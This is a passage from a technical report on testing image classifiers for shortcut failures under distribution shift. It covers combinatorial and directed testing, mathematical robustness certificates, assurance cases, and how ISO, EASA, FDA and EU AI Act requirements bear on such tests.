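The 25 combinations greatly reduce the testing needed, but they include only a fifth of the possible sets of three levels from different factors. A detector that fails only on distant pedestrians in dark clothing at night could easily pass. UrbanCars has three factors (car, scene and object) with two levels each, and the smallest test that covers every pair uses four of the eight combinations. Only one of those four has both an unusual scene and an unusual object, so the test would reveal the 69-point drop for urban cars or for country cars, but not for both. The mixture limit also applies only to the combinations tested, which are 0.16% of the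 total in the larger example. Extending it to the others requires assuming that failures never depend on three or more factors at once.

A developer can also search for failures by starting with pictures that are difficult for the model and changing them to make it fail. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a search of this kind for whole datasets, which looks for the small, plausible changes in the data that most reduce a model's performance, such as an ageing patient population for a diagnostic model. Such a search can find a weakness with far fewer pictures than random testing. But if it finds nothing, that doesn't establish an error limit, because the developer didn't draw the pictures at random. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, call it invalid to infer that a model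 is robust because an attack on it failed.

These methods work best together. A developer could use a directed search to find suspicious combinations, test each one on at least 300 pictures, and use random sampling to estimate the average error.

### Certificates for limited shifts

Some researchers try to prove that accuracy can't fall below a certain level for any shift up to a given size, so that they don't have to test each new condition. Such a proof is called a certificate. Its usefulness depends on how the size of a shift is measured.

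Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure the shift between two collections of pictures by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other. For colour shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue values each by 2 raised to a chosen power, then rescale the picture. The size of the shift is the length of the vector formed by the three powers. For example, making red 15% stronger in every picture is a shift of at most 0.2.

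Their method randomly recolours each picture before the classifier sees it. Two pictures that differ slightly in colour then produce heavily overlapping sets of recoloured versions, so the classifier can't treat them very differently on average. If σ is the strength of the random recolouring and ε is the average size of the shift, the accuracy of the randomised classifier can change by at most

erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

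where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the limit is 8 percentage points, so a classifier with 90% accuracy would keep at least 82%. With ε = 1, the limit is 38 points. The guarantee covers every colour shift of that average size, including one chosen by an attacker, and it makes no assumptions about the network's design.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-110 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Calculating a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. One version kept a single colour channel, chosen at random, and guaranteed 87.1% accuracy however large the colour shift. The guaranteed accuracy for hue shifts didn't depend on their size either.

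Recolouring can't turn a meadow into a beach, however, and the method assigns an infinite distance to any two pictures that the chosen transformation can't turn into each other. If the background changes from grass to sand in even a small share of the cow pictures, the average distance becomes infinite and the certificate guarantees nothing.

Kumar and colleagues also have a version that measures the change in pixel values. A new background then has a finite size, but it is still far too large for the certificate to be useful. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the background covers two-thirds of the picture and each of those numbers changes by 0.3, the distance is about 13.6. Even with random noise of σ = 1, which is strong enough to obscure most of the picture, the certificate would allow accuracy to fall by almost 100 points. If only 5% of the pictures had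 new backgrounds, it would allow a fall of 27 points, although the fall could be at most 5 because the other 95% of the pictures are unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that fixed measures of distance may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave shifts such as weather to future work.

### A certificate that covers background frequencies

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure how much the frequencies of pictures change instead of how much each picture changes. Their measure, the Hellinger distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pictures in common. If only the shares of the groups change, from p to q, the distance ρ is given by

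ρ² = 1 − sum over groups of √(p × q)

For a classifier with an original error of e, the error after any shift of this size or smaller is at most

e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

provided that ρ² is no larger than 1 − √e. The calculation needs no access to the inside of the network, and Weber and colleagues applied it to models as large as EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet.

This certificate can cover a change in how often each background appears. Suppose the usual background appears in 95% of the original cow and camel pictures and in 50% of the new ones. Then ρ is 0.39, and a classifier with an error of 5% on the original pictures can have an error of at most 50% on the new ones. The background-only rule from the earlier example has exactly these two error rates, so it reaches the limit.

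However, the certificate gives the same 50% limit to every classifier with an original error of 5%. A classifier that used only the animal's shape and was wrong 5% of the time in every group would still be wrong 5% of the time after the shift, but the certificate wouldn't distinguish it from the background-only rule. Testing the four groups separately would reveal the difference, so a developer who has group labels can get a much better guarantee from this simpler method.

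The distance also reaches its maximum when the new backgrounds never appeared in the original data. Weber and colleagues encountered this with coloured digits. In training, one group of digits was always green and the other always red, and the test swapped the colours. No test picture could have occurred in training, so the distance was 1 and the certificate couldn't cover the full reversal. They therefore mixed the two sets in different proportions. With equal parts, a classifier that made no errors in training could have an error of at most 50%, the same error as a classifier that relies entirely on colour.

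To apply the certificate to a real shift, a developer would also need to know the shift's size, measured as a Hellinger distance. Weber and colleagues describe estimating this distance from real data as largely an open problem. Guarantees of this type can also become uninformative well before the distance reaches its maximum. In a forecasting task, *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) found that a bound based on the Hellinger distance gave no guarantee under moderate to large shifts.

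### Later certificates

Gokavarapu and colleagues prove a limit of the form

average loss after the shift ≤ original average loss + ρ × L

where ρ is now a Wasserstein distance and L is the most that the loss, a penalty between 0 and 1, can change when a picture changes by one unit. If the original loss is 0.05, L is 0.5 and ρ is 0.2, the loss stays at or below 0.15. For the background change of 13.6 units in the CIFAR-10 example, L would have to be below 0.07 for the limit to mean anything. The proof also assumes that the right label for any given picture stays the same.

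*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the single number L with a curve that records how much the loss can rise at each distance. This limit is tighter because the loss may rise steeply at first and then level off, and it also works for losses that have no finite L. It still holds only for a fixed amount of change, so the developer has to decide how far the data might shift.

Other researchers describe the shift with a generator instead of a distance. They train it to produce one kind of change, then prove that a classifier gives the right answer for every picture the generator can make within a chosen range of settings. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), this works only for classifiers smaller than common ones such as ResNet, and the value of the proof depends on how accurately the generator models the real shift. As an example of the scale, the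 task on "real-world distribution shifts" in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) used handwritten digits that a generator had slanted.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to certifying a change of scene. A model such as CLIP turns a picture and each possible label into lists of numbers, then chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Yang and colleagues take two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" (a kind of dumpling) and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and gradually turn the picture's list from the first towards the second, leaving the part unrelated to either unchanged. The similarities follow simple curves, so the researchers can calculate exactly where the chosen label changes. For one picture of a gyoza, the label changed to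 "samosa" 77% of the way to the second description.

The second description can also be a scene, such as "a photo of gyoza on a plate", and the test needs no extra pictures. But the proof covers the model's internal numbers, not photographs. A real photograph of the same gyoza on a plate might produce numbers far from the calculated path, particularly if the model associates plates with another food. The certificate also applies to a single picture, so it doesn't limit the error rate for a group of pictures. A developer could use it to choose which scenes to test with real pictures.

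### Where the test fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a detector that tells a car to brake for pedestrians, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are clear | A written list of roads, weather, lighting and cameras | Drivers use the system elsewhere |
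| The test groups cover those conditions | Hazard analysis, traffic data, accident reports | A cue or combination that nobody listed |
| The error in each group is below the limit | Controlled shift test | Too few independent pictures, or tuning to the test |
| The test pictures represent real ones | The same detector tested on matched real and simulated scenes | A gap that varies between groups |
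| The car stays safe when the detector fails | Second sensor, monitoring, tests of the whole car | Both sensors fail in the same scenes |

A controlled shift test mainly supports the third row. A pass can't make up for a gap in the second row, however many pictures the test contains. A failure is easier to interpret. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in front of hedges, the claim about group errors is false until the developer fixes the detector or excludes roads with hedges from the operating conditions.

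The test can also check whether a backup detector tends to fail in the same cases as the first. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If they learned the same shortcut from similar data, they could fail together in nearly 1% of cases, and the second detector would add almost nothing. Running both on the same controlled pictures and counting the joint failures would show whether their errors are closer to independent or shared.

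### What standards and regulators ask for

The international standard for road vehicles ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. One example is a camera system that misses a pedestrian because of the background, even though no part has broken. The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. A controlled shift test suits the first task well, but it can't show that few unknown hazards remain. The standard includes simulation as a test method, so artificial pictures can form part of the evidence if the developer can justify relying on the simulation.

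ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how developers should manage data and build a safety argument. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions, which is close to the second row of the table. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for consultation.

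The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting results for relevant subgroups of patients. Reporting results for patients with and without a chest tube would fit that approach. Separate FDA guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan to make to a model and how they will test them. Because retraining can bring a shortcut back, the plan should include repeating the controlled test.

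None of these documents appears to require a background or shortcut test by name, or to set a pass mark for one. They also don't appear to allow synthetic pictures to fully replace real test data.

The EU's AI Act is more general still. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It mentions neither shortcuts nor synthetic images. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article doesn't specify which metrics to choose, so a manufacturer could report average accuracy and omit the figure for the worst group. The article also allows backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness.

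These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the aviation law. The original Act placed medical devices in Section A, where Article 15 does apply. But the amendment lets the Commission limit that where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

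Manufacturers also lack an official method for showing that they comply. A system that meets a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, counts as meeting the corresponding requirement of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers quality management. The others were still in development after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. For now, a manufacturer that wants to use a controlled shift test as evidence of robustness must itself choose the groups, the number of pictures and the acceptable error rate, and defend those choices.
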